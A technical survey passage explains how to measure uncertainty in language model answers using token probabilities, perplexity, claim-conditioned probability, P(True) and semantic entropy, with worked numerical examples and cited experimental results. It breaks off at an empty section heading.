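# Measuring uncertainty in language model answers and reasoning with token probabilities and repeated sampling

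## Language model probabilities and the meaning of uncertainty

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It answers questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, and the wording seldom shows which. Researchers therefore look for a numerical measure of uncertainty that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Two kinds of measure need only the model's ordinary output. Token-probability measures use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens as it wrote. Sampling-based measures use the differences between several answers to the same question. Researchers first developed both kinds for short answers to factual questions. They now want to apply them to the reasoning that many models write out before answering, where it is much less clear what the measures should represent.

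### From token probabilities to text

At each position the model turns the text so far into a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are its logits, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. A decoding rule picks one token, appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole answer, its sequence likelihood, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

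p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence likelihood of about 0.68.

The variation among sampled answers depends on the decoding settings as well as the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Two settings, temperature and top-p, commonly alter the probabilities used in sampling. Temperature divides every logit by a number before the softmax. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales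 their probabilities to sum to 1. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it keeps the first two tokens and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33.

Entropy is the usual summary of how far a distribution spreads:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the result is in bits, or in nats if the logarithms are natural. If "yes" and "no" each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.08 bits, and when one outcome is certain it is zero. The three tokens above have an entropy of 1.30 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.86 bits at 0.5, although the model is the same. One can compute entropy over the next token, over whole output strings (predictive entropy), or over meanings, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer (semantic entropy).

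### Spread, confidence and the chance of being right

In this literature, "uncertainty" can refer to the spread of a model's outputs, the confidence the model states, or whether its answer is correct, and these three don't always agree. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia in 95 of 100 samples and Canberra in the other five. The spread of its answers, measured as entropy, would be small, at about 0.29 bits. If a user asked how sure it was of "Sydney", it might write "80 percent", even though the answer is wrong.

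Spread describes the model's whole distribution of answers to a question, while confidence applies to one particular answer to that question. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that spread has no ground truth, since no fact about the world makes 0.29 bits the correct figure. Confidence works as a forecast, which can be tested only against whether the answers are correct. A single answer to a question with a settled solution is either right or wrong, so giving it a 70 percent chance of being right means that about 70 in 100 comparable answers are right. That percentage depends on which answers one regards as comparable.

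The probability a language model assigns to an answer is how likely the model is to write it, not how likely the answer is to be correct. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), entropy represents real uncertainty only if the model has seen all possible responses in training and has fitted the training distribution without bias. No actual model meets these conditions. Models also repeat some wrong answers consistently, and a measure of the spread among sampled answers then gives those errors a low score. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes more generally that model probabilities do not by default correspond to any "true" probability. Low spread is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that it has accompanied correct answers on similar questions.

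Real data are a limited check on a model's probabilities because they usually contain only one outcome for each input, not the probability of that outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated cases. A program draws a set of underlying factors, computes an outcome from them by a fixed rule, and writes a memo that omits some of the factors. The same memo can arise from different hidden factors, so the researchers can add up the cases to calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo. For example, one memo about a healthcare company corresponds to a 12.3 percent chance of default within a year. Models see only the memo and some example memos with known outcomes. The method gives a true probability for every input, but it covers yes-or-no predictions in invented settings, and there is no comparable standard for open-ended answers.

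### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A long tradition in statistics divides uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself: no amount of training data will predict a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data would reduce it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) has the example of a person who never wrote a cookbook. A model may be unsure about the book, but a training text that stated the fact would remove the doubt. To make the division exact, statisticians treat the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as uncertain too. Write θ for one full setting of the parameters, and imagine many settings that are all plausible given the training data. The entropy of their averaged prediction splits into two terms:

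H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

The term E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] is the entropy of the answer under each parameter setting, averaged across settings, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The term I(y; θ | x) is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It grows as the settings disagree more, and it measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, there may be two equally plausible settings for a yes-or-no question. If both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

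A language model in use has one setting of its parameters θ, so the mutual information is zero by construction and all the entropy is counted as aleatoric, whatever caused it. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A predictor may give heads a probability of 50 percent because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two kinds of coin with opposite biases. Both predictors output the same probability, and repeated sampling from either only estimates that probability.

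Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the distribution. Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent real-world answers to the same question and give it one answer while it predicts the other. If the coin is fair, one observed head does not change the prediction for the next toss. If half the coins land heads 90 percent of the time and half 10 percent, one head should raise the prediction from 50 to 82 percent, and the size of the increase shows the model's ignorance about the coin. Most training text does not come in such pairs, and an easier substitute is to compare different models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5 percent of cases where one model's spread was lowest and found that disagreement across models was significantly higher for the wrong answers among them. Comparing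 models will not catch an error that they all share.

Although the spread in a fixed model's answers is formally aleatoric, it can help detect gaps in the model's knowledge, mostly because of which questions are chosen. When a question has exactly one right answer, the world contributes no randomness, so any spread must come from the model. This inference fails when a question has several good answers or an unclear meaning. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Certainty* that current uncertainty measures perform well on unambiguous questions but close to random on ambiguous ones.

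A more controlled test found a similar but smaller drop. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 triplets of related questions. Each triplet has a question with one answer, one that accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer. They measured how much accuracy improves when one discards the most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 matches a perfect ordering. All 16 methods of measuring uncertainty did worse once knowledge gaps were no longer the only source of uncertainty. Between questions with one answer and those with several acceptable answers, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.42 for sequence likelihood and from 0.61 to 0.26 for confidence that the model states in words.

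Some researchers doubt that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is sound. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular definitions contradict one another even in toy problems. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to "certainly yes" and "certainly no", its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under the mutual-information definition, because the two candidates disagree completely, but close to a minimum under a definition that counts the remaining candidate models, because only two are left. Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. When someone fits a straight line to curved data, the leftover error is irreducible if they consider only straight lines, but reducible if they allow curves.

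Conversation makes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even harder to apply, because a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country. If a user asks for the date without naming a country, the uncertainty looks aleatoric because no further training would settle the answer, but it also looks epistemic because one follow-up question would. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the split does not suit interactive language models, and that a system should instead notice what information is missing, ask for it, and explain any remaining doubt in words. They accept that the terms are still useful for some purposes, such as deciding which training data to collect, provided that authors say which definition they mean. This conclusion seems right. The entropy formula is well defined once someone has fixed the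 set of models and the inputs, but it does not determine which doubts are reducible in general. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise treat the split as a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually test an uncertainty score against answers known to be right or wrong, whatever the theory behind the score. One test is whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.4 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a wrong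 and a right answer, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.86 for 16 methods tested on trivia questions with LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The best of these methods had been trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

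The other requirement is calibration, which concerns the confidence values themselves. About 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right. To compute the expected calibration error, one groups answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.1.

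A score can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. In the same example, 13 of the 20 answers are right, so a score that assigned 0.65 to every answer would have a calibration error of zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, which makes it useless for deciding which answers to check. The original scores are worse calibrated but rank slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.55. Halving every confidence value doesn't change the AUROC but can make the calibration much worse. Sending the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human reviewer requires good ranking, while showing users a percentage requires good calibration as well.

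### Reasoning traces and access to the model

Many models write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token in the trace has a probability, and the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on the trace. A model may therefore give its answer a very high probability after one sampled trace and still reach a different answer after another. Some researchers also track uncertainty through the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), for example, estimates aleatoric and epistemic terms as generation proceeds, and interprets a falling epistemic term as movement towards the kind of output the model was trained on. Uncertainty in a single step is harder to define, because a step often has no reference answer.

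The measures a user can compute depend on their access to the model. Some providers give only black-box access, which returns text alone. The user can then compare several sampled answers or ask the model to state its confidence, but cannot compute a sequence likelihood. Gray-box access adds token probabilities or logits, which allow a score to be computed from a single output. White-box access adds the model's internal states and generally requires running the model oneself. Even when probabilities are available, sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one.

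Measuring uncertainty involves three decisions, made in order. The first is what to measure: whether the answer is correct, whether the supplied documents support it, whether the question has a single clear reading, or whether the written explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Liang and colleagues report that most existing work measures correctness, often without defining it. The second decision is which signal to use, either the probabilities of one output or the differences among several, depending on access to the model and available compute. The third is how to evaluate that signal, which requires both a rule for marking answers, such as an exact match with a reference or a second model's judgment, and a metric, such as AUROC or calibration error. For short factual answers, all three decisions have workable defaults, and the signal that takes the least compute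 is the set of probabilities the model has already assigned to the answer's tokens.

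## Scoring an answer from its token probabilities

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model might answer "Canberra.", which has two tokens with probabilities 0.60 and 0.95, or "The capital is Canberra.", which has five tokens with probabilities 0.30, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. Both answers mean the same thing, so a good measure of uncertainty should give them similar values. The scores in this section all use the token probabilities from a single output and differ mainly in how they combine those probabilities.

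### From sequence likelihood to the least likely token

Sequence likelihood multiplies the token probabilities, which gives 0.57 for the short answer and 0.22 for the long one. Programs usually compute its negative logarithm instead, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately:

−log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the two answers score 0.56 and 1.52, where a higher score means more uncertainty. Some of this gap is due to length alone, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer has a likelihood of 0.90 and a twenty-token answer has a likelihood of 0.36.

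Length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the n token probabilities, and perplexity is its reciprocal:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The two answers have perplexities of about 1.32 and 1.35, so they now look almost equally uncertain.

*CoT-UQ* (2025) uses the ordinary average of the token probabilities and the probability of the least likely token as two simpler baselines. The second is based on the idea that one doubtful token can make a whole answer wrong. But in the long answer, the least likely token is "The", which has no bearing on whether Canberra is the capital.

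Mean token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not choose:

mean token entropy = (1/n) Σ H(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the first token in the example is "Canberra" with probability 0.60, "The" with 0.30 and "Sydney" with 0.10, the first position has an entropy of 1.30 bits in both answers. If every later position has only one alternative to the chosen token, the average entropy is 0.79 bits for the short answer and 0.56 for the long one. The long answer's average is lower because it has more predictable tokens.

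| Score | "Canberra." | "The capital is Canberra." |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Mean token probability | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Least likely token | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean token entropy (bits) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Different scores can rank the same answers differently by certainty. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) use the highest token entropy in a claim instead of the mean, because it did noticeably better in their preliminary experiments. When only the most probable candidate tokens are available, one can compute an approximate entropy by rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, as Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) do in *Kernel Token Contradiction*.

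### What length normalisation repairs and discards

Length normalisation makes a two-word answer comparable with a sentence by averaging over tokens, but the average can hide a single doubtful token among many easy ones. Suppose a model gives the crucial name in a ten-token answer a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.99. The answer's likelihood is 0.18, but its perplexity is only 1.19. An answer of two tokens at 0.8 each has a likelihood of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.25. Perplexity therefore ranks the first answer as more certain, although its crucial name was close to a guess. The normalised value is also no longer a probability, because the values for all possible answers don't sum to 1.

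Experiments have given mixed results on whether normalising is worthwhile. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, compared scores with and without normalisation on trivia questions, search queries and elementary mathematics problems. Normalising lowered the AUROC in all 18 combinations of model, answer style and marking method. The drop was at most 0.015 for short phrases, but between 0.02 and 0.12 for full sentences. They attribute the drop to the dilution of low-probability tokens.

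Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, found nearly the opposite. They measured how much discarding the most uncertain outputs improves accuracy, and perplexity beat sequence likelihood in eight of nine comparisons. On question answering with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, perplexity scored 0.53 and sequence likelihood 0.40. On translation, they scored 0.56 and 0.38. Perplexity also beat mean token entropy in all nine comparisons.

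The difference probably comes from the tasks. A long source sentence needs a long translation, which lowers the unnormalised likelihood regardless of quality. The question-answering tasks in *CoCoA* also range from multiple choice to worked mathematics, whereas Aichberger and colleagues compared answers of one style at a time. Neither paper isolates the effect of the tasks, and the rule for marking answers can also favour some lengths. The evidence leans towards the unnormalised likelihood for short factual answers, and towards perplexity where length varies a lot for reasons unrelated to quality.

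### Why one greedy output can suffice

Sequence likelihood depends on which output one scores. A randomly sampled answer may be an unusual wording with a low probability, even when the model assigns a much higher probability to another output. Aichberger and colleagues argue for scoring the most likely output, a conclusion they derive from the theory of scoring rules.

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution once the outcome is known. It is proper if predicting the true distribution gives the lowest average penalty. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −log p(outcome). If the outcomes come from the model's own distribution, the average penalty is the predictive entropy, which one has to estimate from many sampled strings. The zero-one rule sets the penalty at 0 if the outcome is the most likely string, y*, and at 1 otherwise. Its average is much simpler:

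1 − p(y* | x)

In the example, "Canberra." has a probability of 0.57. No other string can have more than 0.43, so "Canberra." is the most likely string, and the uncertainty is 0.43. Many researchers had already used this quantity as a baseline, called maximum sequence probability, but without a theoretical reason for it.

Finding y* exactly would mean searching an enormous number of strings. Greedy decoding is a cheap substitute, and the resulting score is the greedy negative log-likelihood, or G-NLL:

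G-NLL = −Σ log maxᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here v runs over the vocabulary. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable string. If the first token is A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, greedy decoding takes A. But if A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, the most probable string starting with A has probability 0.275, while the string starting with B has probability 0.45. Such misses seem to matter little in practice, since beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step, raised the AUROC only slightly in the paper's tests.

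The log-probability of the most likely string is also easier to estimate than entropy. Suppose that the strings within 1 nat of the best one together hold half the probability. Six random samples are then enough, by the paper's bound, to come within 1 nat of the maximum with 95 percent confidence. The matching bound for entropy grows with the square of the range of log-likelihoods, and reaches 185 samples when that range is 10 nats. Fewer samples may be enough in both cases, but the bounds help explain why entropy estimates from ten samples are noisy.

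Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL with five entropy measures, each computed from ten sampled answers, on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 settings. Its AUROC averaged 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best entropy measure, a form of semantic entropy. The advantage was most consistent when answers were short phrases. For full-sentence answers from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, G-NLL scored 0.56 and the same form of semantic entropy scored 0.60.

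This is good evidence that scoring one greedy output is a strong baseline for short answers. The theory shows only that p(y*) is a legitimate summary of the model's distribution over strings. It excludes epistemic uncertainty and treats "Canberra." and "The capital is Canberra." as different outcomes.

### One meaning, several wordings

The main weakness of every score so far is that a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. The two Canberra answers together have a probability of 0.79, and other wordings would add more, but the greedy output alone has 0.57. A classifier avoids this problem because it chooses from a fixed list of labels, which text generation lacks, as Kang and colleagues note. A question whose answer can be worded in many ways can therefore get a high uncertainty score even if the model would give the same fact every time.

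The same meaning can be worded in several ways, so adding up its probability normally requires sampling more answers. Several methods try to reduce this problem using only one output, by examining which tokens matter and what their alternatives were.

#### Weighting tokens by relevance

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, start from the observation that function words can contribute much of the measured uncertainty. If a model answers a question about mass and volume with "density of an object", "density" carries the answer, but "of" may have the lowest probability. Their method, tokenSAR, deletes each token in turn and uses a separate model to compare the meaning of the text before and after. One minus the similarity is the token's relevance. After rescaling the relevances to sum to 1, the method uses them as weights:

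tokenSAR = −Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea, but measures how much removing a phrase changes the answer to the particular question. In "Mars is known as the Red Planet", "Mars" matters most if the question was which planet has that name. The method keeps half of the ordinary length normalisation, so each token in an answer of n tokens has weight 1/(2n) + uₜ/2, where the importance values uₜ sum to 1. A 110-million-parameter model predicts these values in one pass, which avoids a separate deletion test for every phrase.

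Weighting reduces the influence of filler, but it doesn't recover the probability that went to other wordings. If "Canberra" has a weight of 0.80 in the long Canberra answer and the other four tokens have 0.05 each, the tokenSAR score is 0.15. That is about half the unweighted average of 0.30, because the improbable "The" now has little weight. If "Canberra" has a weight of 0.95 in the short answer and the full stop has 0.05, the score is 0.49, compared with an unweighted average of 0.28. "Canberra" had a probability of only 0.60 there because "The" was a competing way to begin, and the weighting increases the influence of "Canberra" on the score. The gap between the two answers' scores therefore grows from 0.02 to 0.34.

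The measured gains are also mixed. Bakman and colleagues report improvements on three question-answering datasets with five models when their weights replace length normalisation. Duan and colleagues, using five generations per question, found an average AUROC of 0.678 for tokenSAR, 0.675 for entropy without normalisation or weights, and 0.644 for length-normalised entropy. Removing length normalisation therefore gave most of tokenSAR's improvement over the normalised score.

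#### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues separate three reasons why a model's next word may be uncertain. It may be unclear which fact comes next, such as a person's graduation year or field of study. Several words may express the same fact, such as "art" and "painting". The third reason, and the only one that suggests a factual error, is that the fact itself may be in doubt, with probability spread over "painting", "acting" and "sculpture".

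Their measure, claim-conditioned probability, tries to keep only that part. It takes the most probable alternatives to a word, substitutes each one into the text, and uses an entailment model to compare the result with the original. The entailment model labels each alternative as entailing the original, contradicting it, or neutral. The score for a word is then

CCP = Σ p(entailing alternatives) / Σ p(entailing or contradicting alternatives)

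where the original word counts as entailing itself. Neutral alternatives drop out. In the short Canberra answer, "Sydney" contradicts "Canberra", while "The" should come out as neutral. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 0.86. In the long answer, if the alternative to "Canberra" is again "Sydney", the score for that word is 0.90. The method counts function words as certain, so if the alternatives to "capital" are also neutral, the two answers score 0.86 and 0.90 overall, instead of 0.57 and 0.22.

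A claim's score is 1 minus the product of its word scores. Scoring each claim separately makes it possible to flag one doubtful claim in a long text. In a generated biography of the singer Madonna, the method highlighted a wrong number of Grammy awards, while plain probability highlighted a correct claim. The method requires an entailment check for many alternatives at each word, and the result depends on how the entailment model classifies unfinished sentences.

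#### Grouping tokens without an entailment model

Semantic token clustering avoids most of that computation. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, use the model's own token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside it, to sort the vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of similar tokens, such as "TV", "tv" and "television". This is done before any question arrives and takes between one and 34 minutes per model. For each token in the answer, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same cluster. It also adds the probabilities of tokens that match the beginning of the text that follows, so "tele" counts towards "television". The uncertainty score is one minus the product of these sums.

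The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 mark the answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), 0.88 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, and 0.72 to 0.77 on WebQuestions. The table gives results for two of the models. Its last column shows the extra time for 3,610 questions from Natural Questions with Llama-3 8B.

| Score | Natural Questions, Llama-3 8B | TriviaQA, Llama-3 8B | Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 14B | TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 14B | Extra seconds |
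|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.705 | 0.865 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.1 |
| Answer probability | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.748 | 0.882 | not reported |
| tokenSAR | 0.682 | 0.853 | 0.708 | 0.867 | 49 |
| P(True) | 0.546 | 0.640 | 0.725 | 0.869 | 41 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.763 | 0.878 | 0.804 | 0.888 | 375 |
| Semantic token clustering | 0.777 | 0.882 | 0.798 | 0.900 | 6 |
| Semantic entropy (sampled answers) | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.832 | 1,071 |

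Clustering improved on plain answer probability for every model and dataset, by 0.01 to 0.06. It roughly matched claim-conditioned probability and took a small fraction of the time. TokenSAR did no better than perplexity on any of the 18 pairs of model and dataset. The answers were short, so they contained little filler for it to discount. Answer probability beat perplexity on 14 of the 18 pairs, which fits the results of Aichberger and colleagues on short answers.

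Clustering can merge only similar tokens. "Canberra" and "The" belong to different clusters, so the method would leave the 0.60 in the example unchanged. The clusters also ignore context, so a word with two senses belongs to only one cluster. The researchers left numerals out of the clustering because unequal numbers can have similar embeddings.

Dentan and colleagues look for candidate tokens that contradict one another. After "$1,", a model might give high probability to both "699" and "499", which would give different prices. Before a noun, it might split its probability between "an" and "the", which makes no difference to the facts. Their method counts which tokens appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. It treats candidates with many shared neighbours as contradictory, because they can replace each other in a sentence. It then combines these relations with the candidates' probabilities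 in a matrix and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues. For two equally likely candidates, the entropy is 1 bit if they contradict each other completely and close to zero if they don't contradict each other at all.

Across 16 models and four European languages, claim-conditioned probability still did best overall, with the new method a close second. The new method was at least eight times faster, and it did better when flagging only the most suspicious claims. Over the range where a method finds up to a fifth of the errors, an average of 78 percent of the new method's flags were correct, compared with 69 percent for claim-conditioned probability.

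### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another way to avoid the wording problem is to ask the model to judge its answer in one word. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first have a model propose an answer. They then show it the question and the proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". "Canberra." and "The capital is Canberra." should get similar values because they make the same claim, and the model's probability of writing either wording no longer enters the score.

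The same paper found that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when each option has a letter, so that one token stands for each answer. The researchers would not expect this for free text, where probability is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". P(True) gives the model a fixed set of options even when the question is open. It was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples of judging whether an answer is true, and less so without them, but the examples did little for the AUROC. Fine-tuning on human feedback made the probabilities look miscalibrated on several tests, although adjusting the temperature corrected much of this.

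Models tend to find their own answers plausible, which introduces error into their self-judgments. How well self-judgment works also depends heavily on the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that it improved with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the AUROC of P(True) on Natural Questions was 0.49 for Mistral 7B, no better than guessing, and 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B. On TriviaQA, the Qwen model reached 0.87, close to the other single-output scores. Relying on P(True) for a new model without testing it on questions with known answers would be a mistake.

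P(True) differs from the confidence a model states in words. If a user asks for a percentage and the model writes "90 percent", that number is generated text, which may change from one sample to the next and need not match the probability of "True". Stated confidence is practical because it requires only text. Its usual fault is overconfidence. Cao and colleagues note that models often express high confidence in plausible but wrong answers.

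### Which scores an interface allows

These methods need different amounts of access to the model. Sequence likelihood, perplexity, the least likely token and G-NLL need only the probability of each output token. P(True) needs a second request and the probability of one particular token. Token entropy and claim-conditioned probability need the most likely alternatives at each position, and semantic token clustering needs the full distribution and the embeddings.

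Researchers give partly conflicting accounts of whether commercial models provide token probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues write that modern interfaces typically provide the probabilities of generated tokens, whereas Vashurin and colleagues call text-only access quite common. Cao and colleagues report that closed models typically withhold both logits and embeddings. These are general remarks rather than surveys of providers, so a developer has to check the current documentation for the exact model. The developer also needs to know whether the returned probabilities are calculated before or after the temperature setting is applied.

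If a model reasons before answering, the developer also needs to know whether the probabilities cover the reasoning trace or only the visible answer, because the answer's probabilities depend on the one trace the model sampled.

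## Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

A single output shows only the probability of one wording. Sampling ten outputs to the same question shows how much the model's wording and answer vary, but only variation in the answer suggests an error. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread, so differences in wording alone don't increase it. It was developed from an older measure, entropy over whole strings, which counts every wording as a different outcome.

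### Entropy over strings

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, examined how to estimate this entropy for machine translation and speech recognition. Predictive entropy is

H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x)

where the sum runs over every string the model could write. A vocabulary of K tokens allows Kᴸ strings of length L, which is far too many to list. One can instead sample S strings and average their negative log-likelihoods:

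H(Y | x) ≈ −(1/S) Σ ln p(y⁽ˢ⁾ | x)

This works because each string appears among the samples in proportion to its probability. Malinin and Gales also normalise each term by the length of its string. They combine the predictions of several models, which lets them estimate epistemic uncertainty as well. Later work on large language models mostly samples from one model, because training several is too expensive.

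If the interface returns only text, the share of samples with each wording can stand in for its probability. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times:

| Sampled answer | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 4 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 2 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra." | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney." | 2 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne." | 1 | Melbourne |

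The five strings have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so their entropy is about 1.47 nats. The three meanings have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so their entropy is about 0.80 nats. The difference of 0.67 nats comes entirely from the wording of the Canberra answers. The three wordings have an entropy of 0.96 nats among themselves, which is multiplied by 0.7 because they make up 70 percent of the samples.

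Paraphrases can therefore hide the difference between a settled answer and a guess. If ten samples all named Canberra but each was worded differently, the entropy over meanings would be zero, while the entropy over strings would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

### Semantic entropy step by step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to remove the effect of paraphrases. The method samples several answers from one model, then tests whether pairs of answers entail each other, using the same kind of entailment model as claim-conditioned probability. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, so they count as one meaning. The test must succeed in both directions because a precise answer can entail a vague one that doesn't entail it.

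The grouping is greedy. The first answer starts a group, and the procedure compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group. The later answer joins a group if it and that first member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. Comparing every pair of ten answers would take 45 comparisons, but this procedure takes at most 24 when the answers form three groups.

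The probability of a meaning c is the total probability of the strings s that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the strings s in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

No one can add up the probabilities of every string that means "Canberra", so both quantities have to be estimated from the samples. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to do this. Discrete semantic entropy uses each group's share of the samples as its probability, which gives the 0.80 nats above and requires only text. The weighted version adds up the length-normalised likelihoods of the samples in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1.

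Suppose each Canberra answer has a length-normalised likelihood of 0.75, each Sydney answer 0.50 and the Melbourne answer 0.40. The group totals are 5.25, 1.00 and 0.40, which give shares of 0.79, 0.15 and 0.06. The weighted semantic entropy is 0.64 nats. This is lower than the discrete value because the Canberra group has both the most samples and the highest likelihood per sample, so weighting by likelihood increases its already large share.

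The weighted version belongs to both families of measures because it needs several samples and the token probabilities of each. Those probabilities seem to add little. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the two versions assign nearly identical shares to the groups on average, across five models. The probabilities did help in a few cases by reducing the weight of a very rare answer that happened to be sampled. Both versions tend to underestimate the entropy with only ten samples.

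The formula for semantic entropy changed between the two papers. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln p(c | x) over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much influence as a common one. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, that average is 1.42 nats, whereas weighting each term by its probability gives 0.80. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the blog post that accompanied the second paper, OATML (the Oxford research group where both papers originated) reports much better results with the weighted formula. Published values of semantic entropy are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

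### The original experiments

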